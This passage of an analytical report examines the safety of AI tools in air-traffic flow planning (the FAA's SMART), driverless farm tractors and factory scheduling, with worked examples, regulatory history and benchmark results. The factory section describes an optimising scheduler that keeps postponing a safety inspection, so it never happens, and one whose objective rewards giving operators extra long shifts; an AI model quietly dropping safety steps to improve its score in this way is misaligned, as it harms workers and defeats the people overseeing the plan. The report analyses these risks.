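The letter set a deadline of 19 October. Before then, 23 House Democrats also asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, to examine the programme, according to MeriTalk's *House Democrats Seek GAO Audit of FAA’s AI-Based Air Traffic Tools*.

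On 10 November, 50 days after SMART's launch, the FAA announced that it was extending the system to all 22 en route centers, the facilities that handle aircraft between airports. A 90-day evaluation would have run until 20 December. AVweb noted that the announcement did not address the lawmakers' questions about testing and training. Two weeks later, 24 House Democrats wrote that they had still received no substantive information showing that the FAA had validated the system before expanding it. The agency declined to comment publicly and said it would respond directly to the lawmakers, according to CNA's *US lawmakers raise alarm at FAA decision to deploy aviation AI tool*.

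Bedford gave a partial answer when he testified on 1 December. He said the FAA had expanded SMART because aviation stakeholders wanted to test it on routes outside the capital region, that a safety officer was working within the project, and that the software was separate from the systems controllers use. According to MeriTalk, he named no benchmarks when Representative Hank Johnson asked which ones had shown that SMART was ready.

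Testing a forecasting tool on more routes is a reasonable way to learn more about it. If that was the purpose of the national extension, the extension is a larger trial and not evidence that the Washington trial succeeded. Nobody has a clear reason to stop, either, when an evaluation has no threshold set in advance.

### What the 180 reroutes show

The FAA's main published result is that SMART helped reroute 180 flights between launch and 10 November, saving an average of 10 minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel per flight. The savings total 30 hours and about 14,000 gallons. The reroutes averaged fewer than four a day across three major airports, which is enough to show that recommendations can get through the chain of review and change real flights, but too few to show much about delays in the region.

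The FAA reported no comparison group, so the saving rests on an estimate of how long rerouted flights would have taken on their original routes. If that estimate comes from SMART's own forecast, a forecast error can make a loss look like a saving. Suppose the software predicts a 25-minute delay on the original route and suggests a detour that adds 10 minutes. The estimated saving is 15 minutes. But if the delay would have been only 5 minutes, the detour made passengers arrive 5 minutes later than they would have on the original route.

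The average also omits the effect on other flights. Moving one flight out of a crowded sector may save time for the aircraft behind it, which would make the FAA's figure too low, or may delay flights in another busy sector, which would make it too high. The agency could resolve much of this uncertainty by randomly withholding some recommendations and comparing total delay with and without them.

Even a well-measured saving would be evidence only of efficiency. A safety assessment would need other data, starting with how many aircraft SMART predicted for each sector, how many entered it, and how often SMART failed to predict an overload.

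### Whether human review makes the task safe

The FAA and ASI answer safety concerns mainly by saying that people make the decisions. ASI's chief executive, Phillip Buckendorf, said in KUNR's *Do AI and air traffic control mix?* (2026) that "the machine never makes a decision." Shepardson reported in *Lawmakers ask FAA to pause use of new AI tool* that Duffy called the tool essentially "dumb AI".

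This defence is partly right. SMART cannot move an aircraft, and a controller who sees two aircraft converging will separate them whatever the plan was. SMART also does not use a generative model, so it is not prone to the "hallucination" of safety-critical information that worried the lawmakers who asked for an audit. But its forecasts can still be wrong, and human review catches only some of those errors.

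A specialist can judge whether a suggested route looks sensible, but cannot recompute a forecast from 200 data streams in the time available. EASA exempts a tool from formal qualification only if people independently verify all of its output, so on this description SMART would not be exempt. Human review is weaker still when the software fails to predict an overload, because it then makes no recommendation for anyone to reject. Traffic managers might notice the problem from their older systems, but only if they keep checking them while SMART shows nothing wrong.

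The FAA says "local leadership" at a facility can accept or decline a suggestion, according to MeriTalk's *FAA Rolls Out AI-Enabled Air Traffic Control Tool at DC Airports*. But the controller in charge of the sector has to handle the resulting traffic and is most exposed to a mistake. In their October letter, lawmakers asked whether controllers could override a recommendation after their managers had accepted it, and how the FAA would record such overrides. They also raised the problem of automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking, which they expected to be worse among overworked staff.

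The letter cites a White House budget office memorandum that treats AI in "traffic control systems and other systems controlling physical transit" as high-impact, a category that requires testing before deployment, an impact assessment with independent review, and operator training. The FAA could argue that SMART falls outside this category because it only gives advice. However SMART is classified, flow planning is safety-critical in the ordinary sense if a wrong or missing plan can leave a controller with more aircraft than one person can keep apart.

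### How a bad forecast overloads a sector

The average number of aircraft in a sector equals their arrival rate multiplied by the average time each one stays. If 60 aircraft an hour enter a sector and each takes 12 minutes to cross, it holds 12 on average. Suppose its controller can handle 15. A storm then arrives earlier than forecast, pilots detour around it, and each crossing takes 18 minutes. The sector now holds 18 aircraft on average, although they are still arriving at the planned rate.

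A controller's workload can grow faster than the number of aircraft, because any two aircraft might come into conflict. Twelve aircraft form 66 pairs, and 18 form 153. Most pairs are far apart or at different heights, so the number of pairs overstates the workload, but the growth in pairs is why a few extra aircraft can add so much work.

Bedford gave Congress the example of a storm that moved faster than the FAA's weather picture showed, forcing nineteen flights bound for Reagan National to divert. He said SMART's predictive weather data could have helped planners find routes around the storm. He may be right, but the claim is hypothetical, and a plan that relied on SMART would have the same problem if SMART's forecast lagged behind the weather.

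Inaccurate staffing data can overload a sector even in clear weather. If SMART plans traffic for two controllers splitting a busy sector and one is off sick, the other may get more flights than they can handle. This is a realistic risk at an agency still thousands of certified controllers short, according to KRCU's *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace* (2026).

A shared forecast can also lead planners to make the same mistake at the same time. FAA's *MODERN SKIES* (2026), the press release on the contract, states that the present system leaves large amounts of available airspace unused. If SMART wrongly shows a sector as nearly empty, it may send many flights there at once. Planners working from separate sources would also make mistakes, but they would be less likely to make the same one together. An airline's agreement may add little protection if its dispatchers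 use Flyways and Flyways relies on the same forecast as SMART.

Someone could also cause the error deliberately. FMDS uses real-time reports of aircraft positions, so false reports could distort a traffic forecast without anyone breaking into SMART. A GAO audit published on the day SMART launched found gaps in how the FAA handles spoofing and jamming of radio signals.

The FAA's best reply is that sectors already become overloaded and that better forecasts should make this rarer. Whether they do depends on how the agency uses them. If forecasts can be off by up to three aircraft either way, a planner who schedules 11 aircraft for a sector that can take 15 will never exceed the limit, but one who schedules 14 may end up with 17. If SMART cuts the error to one aircraft, scheduling 14 becomes safe. The FAA's leaflet lists getting the most out of existing capacity among the tool's benefits, so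 there will be pressure to schedule closer to the limit. That is safe only if accuracy improves enough to cover the smaller margin, which only a record of predicted and actual traffic could show.

When a sector is overloaded, controllers can slow or hold aircraft and refuse traffic from neighbouring sectors, and the command center can stop departures. A bad forecast is therefore much more likely to cause delay than a collision. But these measures depend on someone noticing the problem early enough, which is harder for a controller who is already too busy. Controllers are the safeguard against SMART's planning errors, but the plan also determines their workload, so an error can make them less able to catch it.

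### The controllers' objection

In a statement after the launch, quoted by KRCU, NATCA said it had taken no part in designing, testing or implementing SMART and so could not speak to its effect on the workforce. Together with Daniels's remarks in April, the statement suggests that the union objects more to how the FAA introduced the tool than to AI in flow planning. Dave Riley, a retired controller, called SMART "a step in the right direction" but doubted that it would do much about the staffing shortage.

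The union's absence matters for the evaluation as well as for labour relations. Controllers would be the first to see an overload that SMART had missed, which would not show up in the acceptance rates or minutes saved. According to CNA, the November letter also mentioned reports of possible FAA retaliation against staff who had warned that such a fast rollout was unsafe. Even if those reports are wrong, staff who believed them would be less likely to report near-overloads, and local managers might hesitate to refuse a recommendation.

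The same letter asked what would keep traffic moving if SMART failed. It mentioned the ground stop of 13 November, three days after the expansion, but Texas Public Radio's *FAA head details causes behind November national ground stop* (2026) reports that Bedford later traced that failure to a contractor's work on a communications line in Arkansas. A first attempt at the work had failed on 21 October. The technician forced through a configuration change despite a fault in the fibre line, and the resulting flood of signals on a backup copper line shut down the network.

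The lawmakers' question about outages still needs an answer, because a failure in planning software can disrupt traffic even when controllers can still separate aircraft, as happened in Britain when flight-plan processing failed in 2023. For now, if SMART fails, planners can return to the older traffic-flow system. But the FAA intends to replace that system with FMDS, which will include SMART, so the agency will need another fallback before it switches the old system off.

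## Driverless tractors and other farm machinery

A driverless tractor acts on its decisions before anyone can refuse them, whereas traffic managers can refuse SMART's advice before any aircraft changes course. If the tractor fails to detect a person, it can run them over.

These machines differ widely in size and speed. In vineyards near Hopland, California, six robots made by Saga Robotics treat vines for mildew at night with ultraviolet lamps. Each weighs about 900 pounds, a tenth as much as a tractor with a spray rig, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). GUSS, a company in Fresno County, makes an orchard sprayer that moves at about 2 miles per hour, according to Hampton's *California to Revisit Ban on Driverless Tractors*. Monarch Tractor, also Californian, sold an electric tractor meant to work with or without a driver. The AI in such machines is narrow and mainly interprets data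 from cameras and other sensors, while more conventional software follows the planned route.

The main international standards are the ISO 18497 series. In 2024 the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) replaced a single standard from 2018 with four parts, covering machine design, obstacle protection, operating zones and verification. The first part (ISO, 2024) sets general design principles and leaves detailed requirements to standards for particular types of machine. The series therefore identifies the problems a manufacturer should solve, but a buyer can't learn from it how far away a tractor must detect a person. It also doesn't cover travel on public roads, including between fields.

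### Mapping the field

Before the first job, someone records the field's boundary, often by driving around it with a satellite receiver, and marks obstacles such as wells and poles. Software then plans the passes and turns.

The third part of the series covers systems that keep a machine from crossing the boundary. ISO's *Agricultural machinery and tractors* (2022), a draft of that part, has separate principles for detecting the boundary, setting operating limits, monitoring and handling faults. BSI's *Agricultural machinery and tractors*, the British edition, excludes the zone itself from the scope. A machine that meets the standard can therefore still drive into a ditch if the farmer draws the boundary on the wrong side of it.

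The map matters most for hazards that sensors tend to miss. The obstacle protection part of ISO's *Agricultural machinery and tractors* (2024) lists holes, mud, steep slopes and water among the things a machine may fail to detect. If someone dug a trench last week, a driver would see it, but a driverless tractor may avoid it only if somebody has updated the map.

### Satellite positioning and the May 2024 storm

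An ordinary satellite receiver can be wrong by several metres. Farm machines reduce the error to a few centimetres with real-time kinematic (RTK) positioning. A base station at a precisely known location measures the error in the satellite signals and broadcasts a correction. A tractor a few kilometres away has almost the same error, so the correction cancels it.

That method failed on many farms at once on 10 and 11 May 2024, when the strongest geomagnetic storm in two decades struck during planting in the American Midwest. Satellite signals cross the ionosphere, a layer of the upper atmosphere, and the storm disturbed it so unevenly that a base station and a nearby tractor no longer had the same error. Guidance became inaccurate or dropped out, and some farmers stopped planting until it recovered. Most of the affected tractors had drivers, who could stop or steer by eye.

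A driverless machine in the same storm should stop, but it first has to detect that its satellite position is wrong, for example by comparing it with wheel rotation and camera images. Without such a check, a tractor could cross the boundary while its own records showed it inside. ISO also lists positioning errors as a reason a machine may detect a person but record them in the wrong place.

A second tractor or a neighbour's is not a backup in a solar storm, because both depend on the same satellite signals as the first. Farms need enough people who can still drive tractors themselves, but planting may have to wait anyway if modern seeders rely on guidance to keep the rows straight.

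### How far a tractor travels before it stops

A tractor covers some ground before the brakes take effect, then more while it slows down. If v is its speed, t the delay and a the rate of braking, the stopping distance is:

d = vt + v² / (2a)

If a tractor begins braking after a delay of 0.5 seconds and slows at 2 m/s², it needs 3.3 metres to stop from 10 km/h (2.8 metres per second). It travels 1.4 metres during the delay and 1.9 metres while braking. From 20 km/h it needs 10.5 metres, because doubling the speed doubles the distance travelled during the delay but quadruples the braking distance.

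Slopes make this worse. On a 10% downhill slope, gravity cancels almost half of the 2 m/s² of braking. The person may also be walking towards the tractor. Monarch once proposed that its tractors should come to a full stop before anyone got within 7 feet (2.1 metres). To do that when someone is approaching at 1.5 metres per second, a tractor has to detect them much further away than its own stopping distance.

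| Speed | Stopping distance, level ground | Stopping distance, 10% downhill | Detection range for a 7-foot gap, level ground, person approaching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 mph (3.2 km/h) | 0.6 m | 0.8 m | 4.2 m |
| 10 km/h | 3.3 m | 5.2 m | 8.3 m |
| 20 km/h | 10.5 m | 17.9 m | 17.5 m |

These figures are based on a constant delay of half a second. ISO warns that the delay can grow when other programs run on the same processor as the detection software. At 20 km/h, the machine travels another 2.8 metres for each additional half second.

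A driverless tractor that starts braking at the edge of a field will stop beyond it, so the software has to brake earlier, allowing for both the stopping distance and the possible error in the tractor's position.

Monarch measured the 7-foot gap from the tractor itself, regardless of what the tractor was pulling. A spray boom that reaches 10 feet out from the tractor's side can hit a person who is more than 7 feet from the tractor.

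### Dust, crops, slopes and a crouching worker

Detecting a person is harder in a field than on an open road. ISO requires designers to prevent missed, late and mistaken detections, but it also warns that no sensing technology works perfectly in all conditions. Dust hides people, blurs their outlines and settles on the sensors. Cameras work poorly in darkness and direct sun. Radar may miss a small target, and a thermal camera may miss a person who is as warm as the ground behind them, which can easily happen on a hot afternoon.

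Tall crops can hide a worker until a tractor is too close to stop. Suppose the tractor's camera is 2.4 metres above the ground and looks across a crop 1.2 metres tall. A worker is crouching half a metre behind the nearest plants, with their head 0.9 metres above the ground. The camera can see the worker's head only when the tractor is within 2.5 metres. At 10 km/h, the tractor needs 3.3 metres to stop, so it hits the worker even if the software recognises them at once. The remedies are to slow the tractor down, to use a sensor that doesn't need a clear view, or to keep people out of the field.

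Uneven ground affects lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. Some lidars scan in a single flat plane. If such a scanner is mounted 1 metre above the ground and the front of the tractor tilts up by 5 degrees, the beam is almost 1.9 metres high at a distance of 10 metres and passes over most people's heads. If the front tilts down, the beam hits the ground. Scanners with several beams reduce this problem.

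In 2019 Stavros Vougioukas, an agricultural engineer at the University of California, Davis, told the state's workplace safety agency, Cal/OSHA, that avoiding workers on foot "is not a solved problem". He doubted that the technology could reliably protect someone who had fainted or who stepped out from behind a tree, according to *Evaluation of Petition No. 571 to amend title 8 section 3441* (Berg, 2019). Sensors have improved since then, but better software cannot detect a person hidden from them by a tree.

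Makers address these problems with redundancy. According to the farm news service Agri-Pulse, Ben Alfi, chief executive of the tractor automation company Bluewhite, told a 2023 conference that its equipment had nearly triple redundancy. Redundancy helps less when the sensors can fail for the same reason. A cloud of dust, for example, can block two cameras and a lidar at once.

Wearable devices can cover some of the gaps. The GUSS sprayer pauses when it comes within 30 feet of a special vest, which is ample at 2 miles per hour. Berg observed a mushroom company testing a similar warning system, based on magnetic fields, after a large human-driven vehicle killed a worker on foot in 2018. Such systems don't protect people without the device, such as children or trespassers. The GUSS sprayer also has bumpers that cut the engine and lock the brakes on contact. If the bumpers are wired separately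 from the detection software, they are an independent safety layer, but they work only after the machine has touched somebody.

A detector can also be too sensitive. If it mistakes tall grass for an obstacle, the tractor stops repeatedly, and the farmer has a reason to turn the sensitivity down. ISO therefore requires manufacturers to prevent adjustment beyond the limits they set.

### Calling the supervisor and restarting

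Under the 2018 standard, a machine that detected an obstacle in its hazard zone had to give an alarm and enter a safe state. The safe state depends on the job, since a mower whose wheels have stopped can still injure someone if its blades are turning.

That standard also required that someone on site or elsewhere be able to supervise the machine adequately and to start and stop it. The supervisor typically receives an alert and a camera image of the obstacle, then decides whether it is a person or a weed. The 2024 obstacle standard has separate requirements for monitoring and for faults. The tractor should be able to stop without the supervisor, who may be watching several machines or have no signal.

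ISO defines autonomous mode more narrowly than most advertising does. The machine must operate without operator interaction, and helping it with an exception counts as interaction. On a strict reading, a tractor that needs a person to resolve every doubtful obstacle is not autonomous throughout the job.

The 2018 standard required a stopped machine to make sure that the hazard zone was clear before moving again. Restarting is dangerous because people approach stopped machines, for instance to clear a blockage, and someone kneeling beside a rear wheel may be outside every camera's view. A farm can protect them with a physical switch that disables the drive and that only a person at the machine can reset, so that a remote supervisor cannot restart the tractor by mistake.

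### California's operator rule

California has the longest-running dispute about whether such protections are good enough. Since 1977, its workplace safety code has required self-propelled farm equipment to have "an operator stationed at the vehicular controls" while it is moving. The rule dates from when driverless tomato harvesters followed furrows, and regulators also wanted to stop workers from jumping off moving tractors. It exempts furrow-guided equipment that travels no faster than 2 miles per hour, provided the operator stays within 10 feet of the controls. The law firm Haynes Boone's *Cal/OSHA Regulatory Landscape* found no similar limit in other states, though it described its review as quick.

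In November 2018, the Association of Equipment Manufacturers asked for an exception for driverless machines used according to their makers' instructions. Cal/OSHA asked where such machines were working and whether they had injured anyone. The association supplied no details, explaining that the data did not exist and that no machine yet worked as the ISO standard required. The Occupational Safety and Health Standards Board, which writes the state's workplace safety rules, refused the petition in 2019.

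In 2021 Monarch obtained a temporary experimental variance allowing it to test driverless tractors on two farms for up to five years. That December it petitioned for a permanent exception. It proposed that a manufacturer first run the technology for 500 hours or a year with an operator on board, then for another 500 hours across all four seasons with the operator off the tractor but on site. The tractors would need obstacle detection, a system to keep them inside the boundary, emergency stop buttons on the sides and rear, and the 7-foot gap. The Cal/OSHA Standards Board's *Proposed Petition Decision of the Occupational Safety and Health Standards Board* sets out these conditions in full.

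The proposal went well beyond the 2018 request, but it gave manufacturers a reason not to record close calls, which are the most useful data from a short trial. A manufacturer would certify its own results and could advance to the next stage only if there had been no accidents or close calls.

Cal/OSHA recommended refusing the petition because the data set was too small. The board's staff wanted an advisory committee to work out benchmarks for detection, emergency stops, restarting and supervision. The board refused the petition by 4 votes to 3 on 16 June 2022, according to the equipment dealers' notice *FWEDA*. The board said writing a rule would be premature while the Monarch trial was still running.

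Several board members objected to the trial's design, according to Agri-Pulse. Neither farm had union representation, and one member, David Harrison, argued that workers there were the least likely to speak up about a serious hazard. Monarch said its tractors had run for more than 1,300 hours without an accident, injury or close call. That is far too short a time to establish that serious injuries are rare, and the record of no close calls is less informative if workers were afraid to speak up.

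### The 2024 memo and the deadlock

In August 2024, Cal/OSHA issued a memo confirming that farms could use driverless machines if no workers were in the "zone of danger", which in practice means empty fields. The agency reasons that a field without employees is not a workplace under its authority. The memo allows much night spraying, but it does not protect people who are not employees, such as a farmer's child or a passer-by, who could be in a field that legally counts as empty.

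In the same memo, Cal/OSHA's chief, Debra Lee, dismissed the Monarch trial as evidence because no workers had been in the fields when the tractors operated, according to Agri-Pulse. The board had refused to act in 2022 partly because it was waiting for that trial. Such a trial could show whether a tractor stayed on course, but it could provide little evidence of how well the tractor avoided workers.

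The board set up an advisory committee in November 2024. Lee wanted it to start with machines under 500 pounds and 20 horsepower that travel no faster than 2 miles per hour. A 9,000-pound tractor and spray rig at 10 km/h has more than 170 times the kinetic energy of a robot at her limits, which supports her caution. But the limits would exclude even the 900-pound robots at Hopland, and the board's chair, Joseph Alioto, doubted that a committee restricted to so few machines could be effective.

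The committee met three times in 2025, and staff then laid out four options, as Agri-Pulse reported:

- allow only small, slow machines near people;
- require a safety driver or nearby observer during testing;
- have Cal/OSHA approve each machine before sale, with prompt reports of accidents and near misses;
- make no new rule and rely on existing variances.

Growers and manufacturers mostly disliked the first three. Michael Miiller of the California Association of Winegrape Growers warned that hundreds of applications would overwhelm Cal/OSHA. Connie Bowen, an investor, said start-ups that raise money every 18 months could not survive waiting a year or more for a permit.

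By the end of August 2026, the board had published no proposed rule, and none of its agendas that year had included the subject. Miiller told The Mendocino Voice that unions want data from Californian farms, but "that data cannot be collected under existing law."

He is right about driverless operation near workers, unless Cal/OSHA grants a variance. But a manufacturer could collect much of the data with a driver on board. The detection system would run while the driver controlled the tractor, and engineers would compare what the system detected with where workers were. This is shadow operation, in which people record an AI system's outputs without acting on them. It would show how often the system misses a crouching worker without putting that worker at additional risk, but not how people behave around a tractor without a driver.

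### The dangers of the driver's seat

Growers have a strong argument that tractors with drivers are also dangerous. Overturned tractors killed roughly 100 people a year on US farms, according to older federal counts. Drivers also breathe dust, handle pesticides and work in extreme heat. Alfi described wearing protective equipment for 10 hours in the sun while applying herbicide. Bryan Little of the California Farm Bureau argues that removing the driver eliminates the hazard, and that regulators should compare driverless machines with present conditions rather than with an unattainable ideal.

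His comparison is the right one, but the answer depends on the job. When a sprayer works in an empty orchard, removing the driver protects the person most at risk and endangers almost nobody else. The memo already allows this. In a lettuce or broccoli harvest, people walk beside the machine. Going driverless still protects the driver, but it removes someone who could see a worker fall. A roll bar and seat belt prevent most deaths from overturning, so farms can get part of the safety benefit without automation.

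Unions distrust safety data that come only from manufacturers, and they worry about jobs. Farmworker advocates add that dust, mud or branches could disable the sensors. Eric Berg of Cal/OSHA warned that robots could set the pace of work and force people to work faster, causing heat illness and strain injuries. Detecting obstacles would not prevent these injuries, so a trial should record working speed and heat illness as well as collisions.

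Growers reply that they cannot find enough drivers, a shortage Alfi put at 15,000 in California. Growers also point out that the ban covers farms but not parks or roadsides, where similar machines already run without riders. These points explain why farmers want the machines but don't show that the machines are safe around workers.

The injury record cannot settle the argument because the advisory committee found almost no data on driverless tractors in California or abroad. Accident reports generally do not distinguish them from conventional tractors, so a lack of recorded injuries may not mean that they are safe. John Shutske, an engineer at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, and other safety experts recommended recorders that capture near misses, along with clear boundaries, warnings for workers and a performance review for each model meant to operate near people. Recorders are especially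 useful because they work even when workers are unwilling to complain.

### What became of Monarch

Monarch filed notices on 19 November 2025 that it was laying off 97 workers. In April 2026 it announced that it would stop making tractors, according to *Monarch Tractor changes business model* (Flammini, 2026). Caterpillar took over the company's technology, according to The Western Producer's *Monarch electric tractor’s future in Canada unclear as Caterpillar takes over*.

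Customers have also disputed whether the tractors could drive themselves at all. Burks Tractor, an Idaho dealer that paid more than $750,000 for ten of them, sued in October 2025. It alleges that Monarch tried and failed to make them work autonomously, then refused to take them back. DanvilleSanRamon reports three federal lawsuits over such questions. Patrick O'Connor, a winemaker who tested a tractor for three years, said it was dangerous in self-driving mode and hit his vines, according to Farm Equipment's *Monarch Tractor Shuts the Doors*. The lawsuits contain allegations and O'Connor's account is one customer's experience, but they give a regulator reason to ask what the tractors in the trial did during their 1,300 hours and how much of that time they drove themselves.

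Owners have had to find their own support. The head of a North American dealers' association, writing in Equipment Dealer Magazine (2026), described a broad collapse in support and communication. In July 2026, a user of the repair site iFixit (2026) was looking for any service documents to help keep the tractors running. Haggerty AgRobotics, a Canadian dealer, was better prepared because it already serviced the tractors it had sold and had modified some of their software. It told The Western Producer that it would run its own software if Monarch's server went down.

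A dealer that changes the software may keep driverless tractors working, but it also becomes responsible for checking that they still detect people and stop in time. Owners without such a dealer may have nobody to fix a newly discovered fault in the detection system. They can still use a human driver if the tractor runs without the maker's server.

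## Factory scheduling

A factory schedule sets the order in which jobs go through the machines and when each job starts. It also determines how long a press runs between inspections and how much time a crew gets to clean a tank. A bad schedule can therefore lead to an injury days or weeks later, even though scheduling software, unlike the software in a driverless tractor, doesn't move anything itself.

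### The job-shop problem

Researchers usually study factory scheduling as the *job-shop problem*. Each job consists of several operations in a fixed order, and each operation needs a particular machine for a known time. A machine can work on only one job at a time. The goal is to minimise the *makespan*, the time at which the last job finishes.

Two rules define a valid schedule. Write s for an operation's start time and p for its duration. If operation a comes before operation b in the same job, then b has to wait for a to end:

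s(b) ≥ s(a) + p(a)

If a and b belong to different jobs but need the same machine, either one can go first, but they can't overlap:

s(b) ≥ s(a) + p(a), or s(a) ≥ s(b) + p(b)

The second rule makes the problem hard, because every pair of operations on a machine adds a choice about which goes first. Ten jobs that each visit ten machines have up to (10!)^10 combinations of orders, or about 4 × 10^65.

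In a small example with two jobs, job 1 needs machine A for 3 hours, then machine B for 2. Job 2 needs A for 1 hour, then B for 4.

| Schedule | Machine A | Machine B | Finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job 1 first | Job 1 from 0 to 3, job 2 from 3 to 4 | Job 1 from 3 to 5, job 2 from 5 to 9 | Hour 9 |
| Job 2 first | Job 2 from 0 to 1, job 1 from 1 to 4 | Job 2 from 1 to 5, job 1 from 5 to 7 | Hour 7 |
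| Job 2 first, after an inspection of B | Job 2 from 0 to 1, job 1 from 1 to 4 | Inspection from 0 to 2, job 2 from 2 to 6, job 1 from 6 to 8 | Hour 8 |

Starting with job 2 saves two hours, and no schedule can do better. Machine B has six hours of work and no job ready before hour 1, so it can't finish before hour 7.

### Why a better schedule makes inspection more expensive

Now suppose B needs a two-hour safety inspection before production each day. The earliest possible finish becomes hour 8, only one hour later than before, because B would have been idle for the first hour anyway.

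A scheduler that can postpone an hour-long inspection gains an hour of production time by doing so. The same is true the next day, so it postpones the inspection again, and the inspection never happens even though nobody decided to cancel it.

If the factory had kept the worse order, with job 1 first, the inspection would have caused no delay, because B is idle until hour 3. Factories used to fit maintenance into idle time, which a good optimiser removes. A plant that installs one should expect more pressure to postpone inspections, even if the old schedule never caused a problem.

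### Fatigue, storage and changeovers

If an AI scheduler's objective counts only late orders, giving an operator a sixth long shift in a week improves the score, even though a tired operator is more likely to reach past a machine's guard. EU machinery law covers the design of the guard, but the schedule affects how tired the operator is.

A schedule also determines which materials are in a store at the same time. Suppose a batch of peroxide waits there from 2 p.m. to 6 p.m. and drums of solvent arrive at 4 p.m. Each delivery is fine by itself, but for two hours an oxidiser is stored with a flammable liquid. A scheduling objective that includes storage costs doesn't prevent this if it counts only the quantity stored.

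During a changeover, when workers prepare a machine for its next product, they often have to isolate the power before they reach inside. If a planner sets the changeover time from past records, and some crews saved time by leaving the power on, the planned time will be too short for the full procedure. The next crew then has to fall behind or take the same shortcut, which adds another short time to the records.

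### Dispatching rules

The simplest scheduling method is a *dispatching rule*, which ranks the waiting jobs whenever a machine becomes free and starts the one at the top. In the example, "shortest operation first" starts job 2 on machine A and produces the best schedule, while "longest operation first" produces the worst.

Dispatching rules are fast and staff can read them, but they are based only on what is waiting now. In *DynaSchedBench*, Cao, Yuan and Liu (2026) tested 24 such rules on 70 simulated problems in which jobs kept arriving and machines broke down. Each rule combined one of eight ways to choose a job with one of three ways to choose a machine. Compared with the best schedule that any method found, the last job finished on average 1.11% later with the best combination and 51.52% later with the worst.

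The worst combination used the shortest processing time for both choices, which probably sent too much work to the fastest machines. The best one took the newest arrival first, but this can leave an old job waiting for as long as new ones keep arriving. The makespan of a finite set of jobs doesn't measure such waits, yet a half-finished batch of a reactive chemical may become dangerous during one. A plant that uses such a rule needs a maximum wait, just as a traffic signal does for pedestrians.

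### Exact solvers

An exact solver can find the best schedule without examining every one. It divides the possible schedules into branches and works out the earliest finish each branch could allow. In the example, one branch contains every schedule that puts job 1 first on machine A. Machine B then sits idle until hour 3 and still has six hours of work to do, so no schedule in that branch can finish before hour 9. Once the solver has found a schedule that finishes at hour 7, it can discard the branch.

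On large problems the solver usually stops early. *Multi-agentic production planning utilising simulation and optimisation* (Korth, Benfer and Lanza, 2026) describes a solver that plans four weeks of production for an automotive supplier. It typically stops when its plan is provably within 5% of the best possible score, which takes between 10 minutes and 3 hours. If a machine breaks down while the solver is running, the plan may be out of date by the time it is finished.

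The solver's proof also applies only to the problem as someone described it. If that description makes an inspection optional, an exact solver will reliably leave it out to save time and prove that no schedule finishes earlier, while a simple dispatching rule might include it by chance.

### Reinforcement learning

A reinforcement-learning scheduler learns a dispatching rule in a simulated factory. Once trained, it can choose the next job quickly and use more information about the factory's state than a hand-written rule does.

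Learned schedulers have the same weakness as the learned traffic controllers that did badly on unfamiliar streets. Cao and colleagues note that the schedulers often perform poorly when the number of jobs or the mix of work differs from what they were trained on. A new product line could therefore require retraining. The learned rule is also a large set of numbers that staff can't read, so if it begins to favour schedules with rushed changeovers, they have to discover this from the schedules.

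### Language models that write schedules

A language model can produce a schedule directly or write a dispatching rule for other software to follow. The survey *Large Language Models for Operations Research* (2026) describes both approaches. In one project, researchers trained a small model on 120,000 examples to solve job-shop problems directly. In another, called SeEvo, a language model generates and improves scheduling rules.

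*REALM-Bench* (Geng and Chang, 2025) tested the direct approach on 14 planning problems, including four job-shop scheduling problems. In one test, each model had ten attempts to schedule three jobs on three machines, allowing for a breakdown of machine A from hour 4 to hour 6.

| Model | Valid schedules | Used the broken machine | Put operations in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1 | 8 | 1 |
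| Claude 3.7 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 7 | 0 | 3 |

Geng and Chang then repeated the details of the breakdown and added that an operation couldn't be split. They report that all three models produced a correct plan on this second attempt, but the plans printed in their paper contain errors. In GPT-4o's plan, machine B works on job 3 from hour 0 to 4 and on job 1 from hour 3 to 5. Claude's plan double-books machines B and C. DeepSeek's plan lists the second operation of job 2 twice, once before the first operation has begun, but deleting that early entry makes the plan valid.

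If the researchers judged the first attempts the same way, the low scores in the table may still be too high. All three models are old, and newer ones may do much better. But the mistakes are instructive because the plans look orderly, and two researchers who were looking for errors accepted them.

*DynaSchedBench* shows that a language model's scheduling performance depends heavily on what it is allowed to output. The study had ten language models from 2025 choose one operation at a time from a list of valid options. On average, their schedules finished 1.01% to 1.93% later than the best schedule found. The best model, Qwen3-8B, was statistically indistinguishable from the best dispatching rule. On this evidence, a plant that already has a good rule gains little from using a language model to make each choice.

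More information didn't clearly help either. With short statistical summaries, the average gap to the best schedule was 0.65%, and with full details of the factory's structure it was 1.66%. Cao and colleagues call this an "Observability Paradox". However, the second average has a standard error of about one percentage point, as large as the difference between the two averages, so chance could explain much of that difference.

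### RACE-Sched: a language model that revises the rule

Language models are also too slow to choose every job on a fast production line. Cao, Yuan and Liu (2026) address this in *Harmonizing Real-Time Constraints and Long-Horizon Reasoning* with a system called RACE-Sched. A short dispatching rule, written in Python, chooses the next job in less than 0.1 milliseconds, while a language model works in the background on a better rule. Each update took between 77 and 114 seconds with the two models they timed.

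The language model starts work after a set number of decisions, or when performance falls far enough below its recent best. It receives the current rule, a summary of recent conditions and rules that worked in factories of similar size. RACE-Sched compiles the model's new rule with access to only a few permitted functions, then compares it with the current rule in a *sandbox*, a simulation not connected to the live factory.

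The factory keeps using the old rule until the new one runs properly and passes three tests. The new rule's average improvement must be large enough, large compared with the variation between runs, and unlikely to result from chance.

The table shows how much later the last job finished than in the best known schedule. It gives the best version of each method on four sets of simulated problems. ReflecSched is an earlier language-model system from two of the same researchers.

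| Problem set | RACE-Sched | ReflecSched | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GEN-Bench, small | 4.97% | 6.71% | 12.03% |
| GEN-Bench, normal | 5.33% | 7.44% | 9.82% |
| MK-Bench | 6.43% | 12.33% | 17.47% |
| JMS-Bench (semiconductor equipment) | 9.37% | 9.29% | 11.02% |

These figures somewhat overstate RACE-Sched's performance, because each is the best result among six language models on that set. The model that achieved the 4.97% result was the worst of the six on the other three sets, so a factory couldn't rely on one good benchmark result to choose a model.

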